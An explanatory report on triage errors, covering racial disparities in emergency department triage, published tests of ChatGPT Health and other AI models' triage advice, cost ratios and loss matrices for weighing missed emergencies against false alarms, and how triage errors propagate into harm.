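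The same group may have more errors in both directions because nurses judge these patients less accurately. Another possibility is that the reference standard is biased, because it depends on what doctors did after triage. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, the rules will count some correct triage levels as over-triage. If doctors also withhold critical treatment from Black patients, the rules will miss some under-triage, and the true gap in under-triage will be larger than the measured one.

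In the study of children, under-triage was more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than among White patients. PECARN, a research network of American children's emergency departments, describes a 2026 study of behavioural health visits in which nurses more often underestimated the needs of children from Hispanic, Black and Spanish-speaking families.

Researchers can't tell from records alone why these gaps exist. As *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) points out, racism also affects who can get health care elsewhere, so patients with the same complaint may not be equally ill when they reach the hospital. Some differences in triage level could therefore be appropriate. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving nurses cases that differ only in the patient's race, although nurses may behave differently in a test.

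With real records, researchers can write software that applies ESI's written criteria to each patient's symptoms and vital signs. They can then compare the levels that nurses assigned to patients whom the software put at the same level. Any gap between racial groups is then harder to attribute to how ill the patients were, but the comparison is limited by how well nurses recorded the symptoms.

### The ChatGPT Health test

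In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to give the public guidance on health, including how soon to seek care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases drawn from 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another with test results or vital signs. According to the Mount Sinai hospital system's own account of the research, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct level of urgency for each case.

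The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. In half the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels. The results below are for the other half, which had one right answer.

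| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The tool did best in the middle and worst at the two ends. Reporting only its overall under-triage rate, which was 9.0% across these 480 responses, would have hidden the 52% rate in the bottom row.

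The 52% under-triage rate comes from 64 emergency responses that covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After a reviewer for the journal questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta. The tool recommended the emergency department in all 128 added responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the tool misses real emergencies.

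The tool made all five ketoacidosis errors when it had laboratory results. In the explanations Ramaswamy and colleagues published, it identified early ketoacidosis but treated normal potassium, stable vital signs or the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring. More information generally helped the tool, but some of the extra information in these cases was misleading.

Comments from friends and relatives who played down the symptoms also influenced the advice. In cases with two acceptable levels, the tool's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt included such a comment and 3.3% when it didn't, mostly towards less urgent care. The published odds ratio of 11.7 could easily be misread as a twelvefold increase in the share of responses that shifted, which rose fourfold. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these cases fell below the acceptable range, so the shifts barely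 affected the under-triage rate. They could still matter to a patient, since a one-level shift can change the advice from "go now" to "go within two days". In cases with one right answer, the comments had no significant effect.

The researchers also checked whether the tool showed suicidal users a message directing them to a crisis line, and found that it did so inconsistently. In one scenario, where the person had identified a method, the message appeared all 16 times when laboratory results were left out and never when they were included. Mount Sinai quotes Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support that less clearly. The message appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) where the person had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) where they had not, a small difference, and nearly all the messages came from two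 of the seven scenarios. The larger failure is that the message was missing from 80 of the 96 responses where the person had identified a method.

Race and gender had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. In the more urgent cases with one right answer, the tool under-triaged 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for White patients. The odds ratio for that comparison could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to more than 7, so the test could easily have missed a gap like the one in the Californian hospitals.

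### Criticism of the test

The researchers required ChatGPT Health to answer with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Gizmodo reported that an OpenAI spokesperson objected to this, saying that in real conversations users and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that can change the risk assessment. OpenAI had also said that the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That disclaimer doesn't rebut the finding, because advising people whether to go to hospital is triage.

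The objection about follow-up questions has better support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other AI models and varied the answer format. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, under-triage was 17% with the original instructions. It was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own style and let the models answer freely, but 21% when the models had to answer those rewritten cases with a letter.

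The AI judges who sorted the free-text answers into levels classified every under-triaged answer as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges had to assign that whole plan a single letter. A physician who reviewed a sample also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, so part of the original 52% may reflect a dispute about the reference standard.

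Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested a different asthma case, which AI models had drafted under a physician's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter.

These results make the 52% a less reliable measure of what happens to ChatGPT Health's users, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product. They also had each model answer afresh in each format, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from changed advice and how much from scoring alone. For a fixed response protocol, though, requiring the model to pick a letter is the more realistic test. Dispatch software looks up responses by category, so it can't use advice like "go in if your ketones are high". If a model gives sound advice in prose but picks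 the wrong letter, the caller gets the response for that letter.

Models may not triage more accurately in real conversation either. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when members of the public supplied the information. Some left out details or misread the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly argue that their tidy cases probably understate the error rate. The best way to settle this would be the test Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, in which the model may ask questions and researchers reply from a script.

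### A more cautious system

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that retrieves reference material before answering. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health. It under-triaged none of the emergencies that included test results or vital signs. Comments that played down the symptoms had no detectable effect.

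OpenEvidence also recommended care for 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health, so its advantage in emergencies came with little extra over-triage on this test. Whether any extra over-triage is worth accepting depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Researchers have since explored this question by reanalysing the ChatGPT Health cases.

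Jia and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.3% for OpenEvidence and 66.2% for ChatGPT Health. But the 71.3% excludes 31 of the 480 cases with one right answer, because OpenEvidence declined to choose a triage level for them. Counting all 480 cases, its accuracy is about 66.7%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's. A refusal isn't necessarily an error, and all the refusals came in less urgent cases without test results. But an organisation with a fixed protocol still has to decide how to handle a case without a category.

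### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators should publish the full confusion matrix as counts, with an extra column for cases that the AI declined to classify. Readers can then calculate any rate with the denominator that suits their purpose. Evaluators should also name the reference standard, state how often the experts disagreed about it, and describe the answer format the AI had to use.

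An evaluation should report misses separately for each true category, since a combined score can hide a failure in one of them. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested three models on 200 invented fever cases based on records from Nigerian clinics. The models had to choose between treating the patient at the clinic, referring them that day and referring them immediately. All three scored 100% on a lenient safety measure, which counted the response to an emergency as safe unless it kept the patient at the clinic. But the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave only 23 of the 100 emergencies an immediate referral and gave the other 77 a same-day referral, which was one level too low.

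Errors of two or more levels need a separate figure because they often lead to a completely different response. In the fictional service, 25 of the 30 missed critical calls still get the urgent response, but the other 5 get the response for minor calls. A report still needs the misses for each category as well. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, made no two-level errors on emergencies and would look perfect on that measure alone.

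An evaluation should also report these results separately for each group the AI might treat differently, at least by race, sex, age and language. Suppose that 40 of the fictional service's 200 critical callers speak little English, and that the AI misses 14 of them and 16 of the other 160. Its overall miss rate is 15%, but it misses 35% of the callers who speak little English and 10% of the rest. The evaluation should print the counts next to the percentages, because a few more or fewer misses would noticeably change the rate for a group of only 40.

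## The unequal costs of missed emergencies and false alarms

An error count gives a missed heart attack and an unnecessary ambulance trip the same weight. To judge whether an AI's errors are tolerable, a service also has to decide how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. This number is the cost ratio, r. A service that would accept at most ten unnecessary urgent responses to avoid one missed emergency has a cost ratio of 10.

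### From the cost ratio to a decision threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of an emergency as p, and the service must either send an urgent response or hold it back. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed emergency cost r. An urgent response turns out to be unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Holding back turns out to be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × r. The urgent response is the better choice when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

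p > 1 / (1 + r)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of an emergency above which the service should choose the urgent response.

| Cost ratio r | Decision threshold | Better choice for a caller with a 10% chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Hold back |
| 5 | 16.7% | Hold back |
| 10 | 9.1% | Urgent response |
| 100 | 1.0% | Urgent response |

Suppose 100 callers each have a 10% chance of having an emergency, and a missed emergency does r times as much harm as a false alarm. Sending all of them an urgent response produces 90 false alarms on average, or 90 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. Sending none of them an urgent response misses 10 emergencies on average, or 50 units of harm if r is 5 and 100 if r is 10. Two services that agree on how likely a caller is to be having an emergency can therefore be right to send different responses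 if their values of r differ.

This approach comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat at once, and if it is between the two, the doctor should test first. A dispatcher can similarly ask another question or consult a colleague, but either takes time. A quick question that separates serious from trivial chest pain is worth asking across a wide range of probabilities, while a slow question is worth much less if the caller may have stopped breathing.

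The formula needs a definition of "emergency" that doesn't include the resulting harm. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the classic model counts outcomes twice when doctors define the disease partly by those outcomes. A service that defined an emergency as any call followed by a death would count the death in both p and r.

### A loss matrix for several categories

The fictional ambulance service has three categories, so one ratio can't describe all its errors. A loss matrix lists the harm for each pair of true and assigned categories. The values here are illustrative, and one unit is the harm of sending the urgent response to a minor call.

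| True category | Assigned critical | Assigned urgent | Assigned minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Urgent | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minor | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each value by the number of calls in the confusion matrix gives the AI's total loss.

| Error | Calls | Units per call | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical labelled urgent | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Critical labelled minor | 5 | 100 | 500 |
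| Urgent labelled minor | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Urgent labelled critical | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Minor labelled urgent | 1,120 | 1 | 1,120 |
| Minor labelled critical | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Total | 1,590 | | 4,260 |

Under-triaged calls account for 2,800 units, about two-thirds of the total, even though over-triaged calls are more than six times as common. Urgent calls labelled minor are the largest single entry, and a manager who watched only for missed critical calls would overlook them.

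A more accurate classifier can have a higher total cost. Labelling every call minor is 80% accurate and costs 38,000 units, while labelling every call critical is only 2% accurate but costs 17,800.

The service can also use the matrix to label a single call if the AI gives a probability for each category. Suppose the probabilities are 4% critical, 26% urgent and 70% minor. The average cost of labelling the call minor is 0.04 × 100 + 0.26 × 10 = 6.6 units. For urgent it is 0.04 × 20 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.5 units, and for critical it is 0.26 × 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 1.66 units. Urgent is therefore the best label, even though the call is probably minor. Critical becomes a better label than urgent once the probability of a critical call passes 1/21, or about 4.8%, the same threshold as for two categories with a cost ratio of 20.

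All of this depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the cost of sending a critical caller the minor response is 1,000 units instead of 100, the AI's total rises to 8,760, and five such calls make up more than half of it. A service comparing two classifiers should check whether the same one has the lower total under several plausible cost matrices.

### Targets in trauma care

Trauma care has had explicit targets for both errors for years. An American ambulance crew must decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, which has specialist surgical teams, or to an ordinary hospital. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the targets: crews should take no more than 5% of seriously injured patients to non-trauma hospitals (under-triage) and no more than 35% of patients with lesser injuries to trauma centres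 (over-triage).

The targets are stricter for misses than for false alarms because misses lead to deaths. Newgard and colleagues cite research in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower mortality in hospital, and 25% lower mortality within a year, at top-level trauma centres than at non-trauma hospitals. Later transfer often doesn't correct the mistake. Fojut (2025) reports in *Over half of severely injured patients* that more than half of severely injured Americans who start at a lower-level trauma centre or an ordinary hospital never move to a higher-level one.

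The figures come from the American College of Surgeons, whose trauma committee has changed them over time. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* (Rehn, Eken and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier version that accepted 5% under-triage and 25% to 50% over-triage. According to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss study, the college tightened its over-triage range in 2014 from 30–50% to 25–35%. These look like professional judgements about what is tolerable and achievable. They don't establish how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, because the number they allow for each miss depends on what share of a service's patients are seriously injured.

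Services mostly miss the under-triage target, which matters more than the over-triage one. The systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. Any rates in those ranges meet the over-triage target but miss the under-triage one, so crews could over-triage somewhat more patients to reduce misses and still meet the target. Under-triage reaches 51% in some studies of children, and half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. An older review of 21 studies, cited in *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, found much wider ranges, of 1% to 71.9% for under-triage and 19% to 79% for over-triage.

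Some of that spread comes from different definitions. At the Oslo hospital that Rehn and colleagues studied, 219 of 2,221 severely injured patients arrived without the trauma team ready, so under-triage was 10%. Staff called out the team for 4,440 patients, of whom 2,438 had lesser injuries, so over-triage was 55%. That 55% is a share of call-outs, whereas the American definition divides by all patients with lesser injuries. The fictional AI's "critical" label would have an over-triage rate of 60% by the Oslo definition, which fails a 35% limit, but only 2.7% by the American one, which easily passes.

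In the Oslo figures, patients who came in with an anaesthetist's crew had 2% under-triage and 35% over-triage, compared with 17% and 66% for those who came with paramedics. Part of the gap reflects the fact that the anaesthetists' patients were more badly injured. But moving a threshold normally lowers one error rate by raising the other, so a crew that does better on both is probably classifying patients more accurately, not just more cautiously.

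Changing the rules implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients*, by Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, cites a study of 11,892 patients in which the 2006 version of the American scheme would have sent 1,423 fewer patients to trauma centres but under-triaged 78. Anyone who accepts that trade-off treats a miss as less than about 18 times as bad as an unneeded trip.

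By the Swiss study's figures, if the hospital stopped calling out its trauma team for every car or truck passenger in a crash, it would avoid 257 unnecessary call-outs and miss 8 severely injured patients, or about 32 avoided call-outs for each miss. If it required a much lower level of consciousness before calling the team, it would avoid 28 unnecessary call-outs and miss 9 patients, or about three for each miss. A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 10 unnecessary call-outs should make the first change but not the second.

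### Recovering an AI's cost ratio

Researchers can also infer an AI's cost ratio from its behaviour. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this with the written cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, so that neither answer could influence the other, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They then estimated the probability at which each model switched from no to yes, and converted that threshold into a ratio. For example, a model that refers most patients above 20% and few below it has a cost ratio of 4.

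Yamin and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to each model's decisions because a model doesn't switch decisions at exactly one value. The resulting rule generally matched 80% to 100% of each model's decisions. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. One was GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI reportedly used in ChatGPT Health.

AUROC measures how well the probabilities separated emergencies from other cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The main analysis covered 576 cases, including 64 emergencies, and left out another 384 where physicians weren't sure the patient needed the emergency department immediately. The AUROCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

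ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The other models caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms in 12% to 28%. Because all the models ranked patients well, Yamin and colleagues concluded that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an implicit weighting against unnecessary referrals rather than from poor medical knowledge. If so, the remedy is to lower the model's threshold for referral, which is much easier than improving its knowledge.

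Yamin and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. The product may not follow a consistent ratio. The researchers also couldn't rerun it, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

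Because the 64 emergencies cover only two conditions, an AUROC of 0.99 is weak evidence of how well the models detect strokes or sepsis. On a broader set of 1,248 cases, which counted doubtful cases as emergencies, the AUROCs of the models at high reasoning effort fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Those scores are still good, but they leave more room for mistakes that changing the threshold can't fix.

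The models' default ratios also don't fit the explanation well. When Yamin and colleagues stated no priorities, the models put moderate to strong weight on avoiding misses, the opposite of what ChatGPT Health appeared to do. The product's tendency not to refer may therefore have come from OpenAI's added instructions, or from having to choose one of four letters instead of answering yes or no.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that the main fault is in how models gather information. They agree that training never teaches a model that some errors do more harm than others, but they worry more about the facts a patient leaves out. They cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models recognised that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases with a full history, and in only 13.8% when 80% of the information was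 missing. Yamin and colleagues used cases that already included the relevant facts. If a caller never mentions that the headache began instantly, and the AI never asks, its estimated probability of an emergency will be too low, and even a cautious threshold may miss it.

### Telling a model the cost ratio

The next step is to write the ratio into the model's instructions. In one version of their prompt, Yamin and colleagues gave a missed emergency a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and asked the model for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

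With a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. In theory, lowering a threshold should catch more emergencies but cause more false alarms, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

Models differed in how closely they followed the stated ratios. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to them with reasoning off or at its minimum. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results.

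Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had much less success. They gave four publicly downloadable models (two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1) the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The prompts stated cost ratios from 20:1 to 1:20, in three equivalent wordings.

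A model that uses the ratio correctly should become more likely to answer "high" as a missed case becomes more serious, and more likely to answer "low" as a false alarm does. Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the larger Qwen and the larger Llama with the original wording passed this test, and both models failed with paraphrased wording. In many of the failures, the answers shifted in the same direction whichever error became more serious, as if they depended on the size of the number and not on which error it described. With one paraphrase, as a missed case became more serious, the larger Qwen became less likely to flag a patient.

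Liu and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and could recover both the patient's risk, about as accurately as standard statistical methods predict it, and which error was worse according to the prompt. But the models didn't reliably combine the two when they answered.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues tested older models, none of which reasons before answering, on a single dataset about a slow-developing disease. Yamin and colleagues also got poor results from GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning, so newer models are probably better at using a stated ratio. But they didn't test their newer models on a series of paraphrases, where even the best of the older models failed. A service should test its exact prompt at several ratios, and do so again whenever the vendor updates the model or someone rewrites the instructions.

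A safer design is to ask the AI only for a probability and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. Managers can then see and change the threshold, and rewording a sentence can't shift it.

### Calibration

This design works only if the service knows what the AI's probabilities mean. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 20% chance of an emergency, about 20% turn out to have one. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated, even though they ranked patients well. A model can rank every patient correctly and still underestimate each one's risk.

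Poor calibration can also make a recovered cost ratio misleading. Suppose a model starts referring patients at a stated risk of 5%, but 30% of patients given that estimate have emergencies. The recovered ratio is 19, which makes the model look very cautious, but the ratio calculated from the true risk is only 2.3.

Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from a modest sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. The hospital sets its cost ratio, counts each miss as that many false alarms, and picks the cut-off with the lowest total. If a model's risk estimates are consistently half the true risk, a hospital with a cost ratio of 10 would choose a cut-off of about 4.5% instead of 9.1%. This corrects the decisions but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the relationship between estimated and true risk stays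 stable, so the hospital has to repeat the process periodically.

The sample should also resemble the hospital's own patients. Emergencies made up 11% of the main test set, while only 2% of the fictional service's calls are critical. A cut-off chosen on the test set would probably be too low for that service and trigger too many urgent responses.

### When in doubt, choose the more urgent category

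Many protocols replace the calculation with a rule of thumb. WikEM's *Field trauma triage* gives the 2011 American version as "When in doubt, transport to a trauma center". The rule is easy to remember under stress, and it pushes crews towards missing fewer serious cases, which trauma services miss too often. But it sets no threshold for doubt. A dispatcher can almost never rule out an emergency entirely, so one who took the rule literally would send paramedics to nearly every call.

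The rule works well while there are enough ambulances for urgent responses. Rehn and colleagues note that over-triage doesn't directly reduce patient safety but can leave fewer ambulances to cover the area. Once a service runs out of ambulances, this indirect effect can outweigh the harm from missed emergencies.

In the fictional service, the AI labels 430 calls critical, but only 170 of them are. Suppose the service has paramedic units for only 350 calls and assigns them at random. Eighty of the 430 calls then have to wait, including an average of about 32 critical ones (170 × 80/430). The shortage delays more critical callers than the 30 the AI missed. False alarms cause the whole shortage, since the service has enough units for all 170 correctly labelled calls.

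A more cautious threshold would make this worse. Suppose the AI caught 180 of the 200 critical calls but labeled 600 calls critical. Misses would fall from 30 to 20, which is an improvement if only sensitivity is measured. But 350 units spread at random over 600 calls would promptly reach only about 105 of the critical callers, down from 138.

The loss matrix doesn't include the delays that false alarms cause for other callers. With 430 calls already competing for 350 units, every three extra false alarms delay about one more critical caller. If that delay does 20 points of harm, the same as labelling a critical call urgent, each extra false alarm adds more than 6 points to the 1 or 2 in the matrix. The weight given to missed emergencies relative to false alarms may therefore suit a quiet Tuesday morning but be far too high on a busy Saturday night.

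When a service gets busy, it would do better to keep its categories unchanged and send units first to the calls with the highest probability of being real emergencies. Raising the threshold instead would repeat the mistake of nurses who downgrade patients because the department is full, and it would make the records unreliable in the same way. Assuming that units are allotted at random is pessimistic, because a classifier that ranks calls well would put most of the 170 real emergencies ahead of the false alarms. To send units in this order, the service has to keep the AI's probability for each call as well as its label.

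### Who should set the ratio

If a service installs an AI without stating a ratio, the AI uses a default one. Yamin and colleagues found that these defaults differed between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model, in ways that clinicians could not easily have predicted. A software update could therefore change how many emergencies a service misses without anyone deciding that it should. The vendor is badly placed to choose the ratio because it doesn't know how many ambulances the service has.

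Doctors know most about how delays harm patients, so they should estimate those harms. But medical training doesn't tell them how many wasted trips a community should pay for to prevent one of those harms. The panel that wrote the 2021 trauma guideline included surgeons, emergency doctors, nurses and ambulance clinicians, and it drew on survey responses from 3,958 ambulance clinicians. Its published membership list includes no patients' organisation.

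Patients have a stronger claim in some settings than in others to choose how missed emergencies are weighed against false alarms. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* builds on earlier methods, one of which sets the threshold by how the patient values their current health. That suits a health chatbot, because much of the time and money wasted on an unnecessary hospital visit is the patient's own. An ambulance sent to one caller is unavailable to everyone else, so the caller's preference can't settle the matter. The body responsible for the whole service should set the weighting, on its medical director's advice and after consulting the public.

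The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms should be set locally. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic can reasonably want different trade-offs. Sasser and colleagues report that their panel didn't want its guidelines called a "national protocol", in case the phrase discouraged local adaptation.

Board members could probably say how many unnecessary trips with lights and siren they would accept to reach one more person in cardiac arrest on time, even though few could name a cost ratio. Staff can then compare that number with the ratio that the current rules imply, as with the Swiss trauma criteria. If the board says 50 and the rules imply 5, the board should reconsider its answer or change the rules.

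A service that uses a single official cost ratio can still treat groups of callers differently. Suppose the board chooses a ratio of 10, which sets the threshold for an urgent response at a 9.1% risk. If the AI estimates risk correctly for most callers but at half its true level for those who speak little English, these callers get an urgent response only when their true risk is above 18.2%. The service would in effect be using a cost ratio of 4.5 for them.

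## How a wrong category turns into harm

In error propagation, a wrong category leads to wrong actions and then to harm in later steps. The loss matrix assigns a penalty of 100 units each time the fictional ambulance service labels a critical call minor. The label harms the caller only when staff act on it, by putting the call at the back of a queue or giving advice on home care while the illness gets worse.

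The amount of harm depends on how often the category is wrong, how far the assigned response differs from the one the patient needed, and how long the case stays on the wrong response before someone or something changes it (the time to correction). An error rate measures only the first of these, so a caller with a broken hip who waits an extra 20 minutes adds as much to it as one who spends the night on the floor.

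Delay in correcting a wrong category matters most for conditions that get worse quickly. A person in cardiac arrest may be beyond help within ten minutes, so almost any correction comes too late. Someone with a slow internal bleed may come to little harm if a dispatcher spots the mistake within half an hour. The values in a loss matrix therefore depend on how long corrections usually take. If the service caught its mistakes sooner, those values would fall, even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

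Missed emergencies tend to take longer to correct than false alarms. When a service sends paramedics to a minor call, the crew soon sees the patient and can report that nothing serious is wrong. When it labels an emergency minor, it may not send anyone who could notice the mistake, which then lasts until the patient rings again, a relative turns up or the service checks. Crews also confirm false alarms in the service's records, while many misses never appear there, so managers may conclude that over-triage is their main problem.

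### Several classifications in a row

More than one person usually classifies a patient. A dispatcher decides whether the call is an emergency. If it isn't, a nurse may ask further questions and decide how soon the patient needs care. An ambulance controller then decides which waiting patient gets the next free vehicle, and a triage nurse assigns a level when the patient reaches hospital. Everyone after the dispatcher may start from the category the previous person chose.

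Suppose each of these four steps handles 95% of seriously ill patients correctly, and the errors are unrelated. Then only about 81% of the patients (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) get through all four without an error. Outcomes may be better, because a later step can repair an earlier mistake, as when the triage nurse sees that a "minor" patient is grey and sweating. But a later step can't help patients who never reach it, such as a caller whom the dispatcher advises to stay at home.

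A second check adds little if it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose a caller who is having a heart attack mentions only a sore shoulder, and nobody asks about chest pain. A supervisor who reads the transcript later will have only the sore shoulder to go on, and so will a second AI model, even if a different company built it. A useful check adds new information, such as the answer to a question nobody asked, a pulse reading or the patient's medical history.

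Knowing the first label can also weaken a check. A nurse who sees "minor" on the screen may assume that a colleague has already ruled out anything serious. Suppose this nurse would catch 80% of under-triaged calls without seeing the label, but accepts the label without much thought three times out of four. The nurse then catches only 20%, while the service records every call as reviewed by a nurse.

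### Calling back every minor caller

The fictional service could correct mistakes sooner by ringing back all 6,985 callers whose calls the AI labelled minor. Of these calls, 5 are actually critical and 180 are urgent. In the loss matrix, those 185 calls account for 500 + 1,800 = 2,300 of the AI's 4,260 units of harm.

Suppose the callback catches 80% of the under-triaged calls, and comes early enough to prevent 80% of the harm in those calls. It then prevents 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the 2,300 units, or 1,472 units. The total loss falls by about a third, from 4,260 to 2,788 units, with no change to the classifier. To get the same result by improving the AI alone, the service would have to cut the number of serious calls labelled minor from 185 to about 67 without adding other errors.

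The benefit shrinks quickly if the callback comes late or the person making it defers to the AI's label.

| Type of callback | Under-triaged calls caught | Harm prevented in those calls | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 4,260 |
| Early, with fresh questions | 80% | 80% | 2,788 |
| Late, with fresh questions | 80% | 40% | 3,524 |
| Early, but usually accepting the AI's label | 20% | 80% | 3,892 |

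The 80% figure for harm prevented is an average, and it probably overstates how much the callback helps the five critical callers. If the callback comes too late to help any of them but still works as assumed for the urgent callers, the total is 3,108 units. The callback also doesn't help the 25 critical callers whom the AI labelled urgent, because nobody calls them back.

Staff would make about 47 callbacks for each under-triaged call they caught. At three minutes each, the 6,985 callbacks would take roughly 350 hours. The saving averages 0.21 units per callback, so the scheme is worthwhile only if the burden of a callback is less than about a fifth that of an unnecessary urgent response. Staff would also upgrade some callers who didn't need it. Sending the urgent response to 5% of the 6,800 minor callers would add 340 units and bring the total to 3,128. The scheme would still look worthwhile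 on these numbers, but a service short of dispatchers might do better to ring back only the callers whose AI classifications were least certain.

### Short delays in Californian emergency departments

*Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how long real patients wait after a triage error. The study compared wait times for patients assigned the wrong triage level with those for similar patients assigned the right one, adjusting for other differences. It used almost the same five million Californian visits as the team's earlier study of triage accuracy, and again judged each level by the care the patient went on to receive.

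Seriously ill patients who were under-triaged waited 8 minutes longer for care than those triaged at the right level. Over-triaged patients with minor problems waited 3 minutes longer than other patients with minor problems, and their visits lasted 42 minutes longer.

The second result is surprising because a more urgent level should get a patient seen sooner. A likely explanation is that many hospitals treat minor cases in a separate "fast track" area. A patient with a sprained wrist who gets level 3 instead of level 4 may miss the fast track, join the queue for the main department and have more tests there. Over-triage can harm that patient as well as others who need the same beds.

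Several features of a hospital probably keep the delays short. An under-triaged patient is in the building, where staff can recheck vital signs and other people will notice a collapse. The patient can also walk back to the desk and complain. And because the Emergency Severity Index sets no waiting times, a nurse who is worried about someone in the waiting room can find them a bed without first having to argue for a different level.

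An 8-minute average could also hide some long waits. The average would be the same whether every under-triaged patient waited 8 minutes longer or one in 15 waited two hours longer and the rest had no extra wait, but the harm would be very different. To find the dangerous errors, a hospital would need to look at the longest delays and those patients' conditions.

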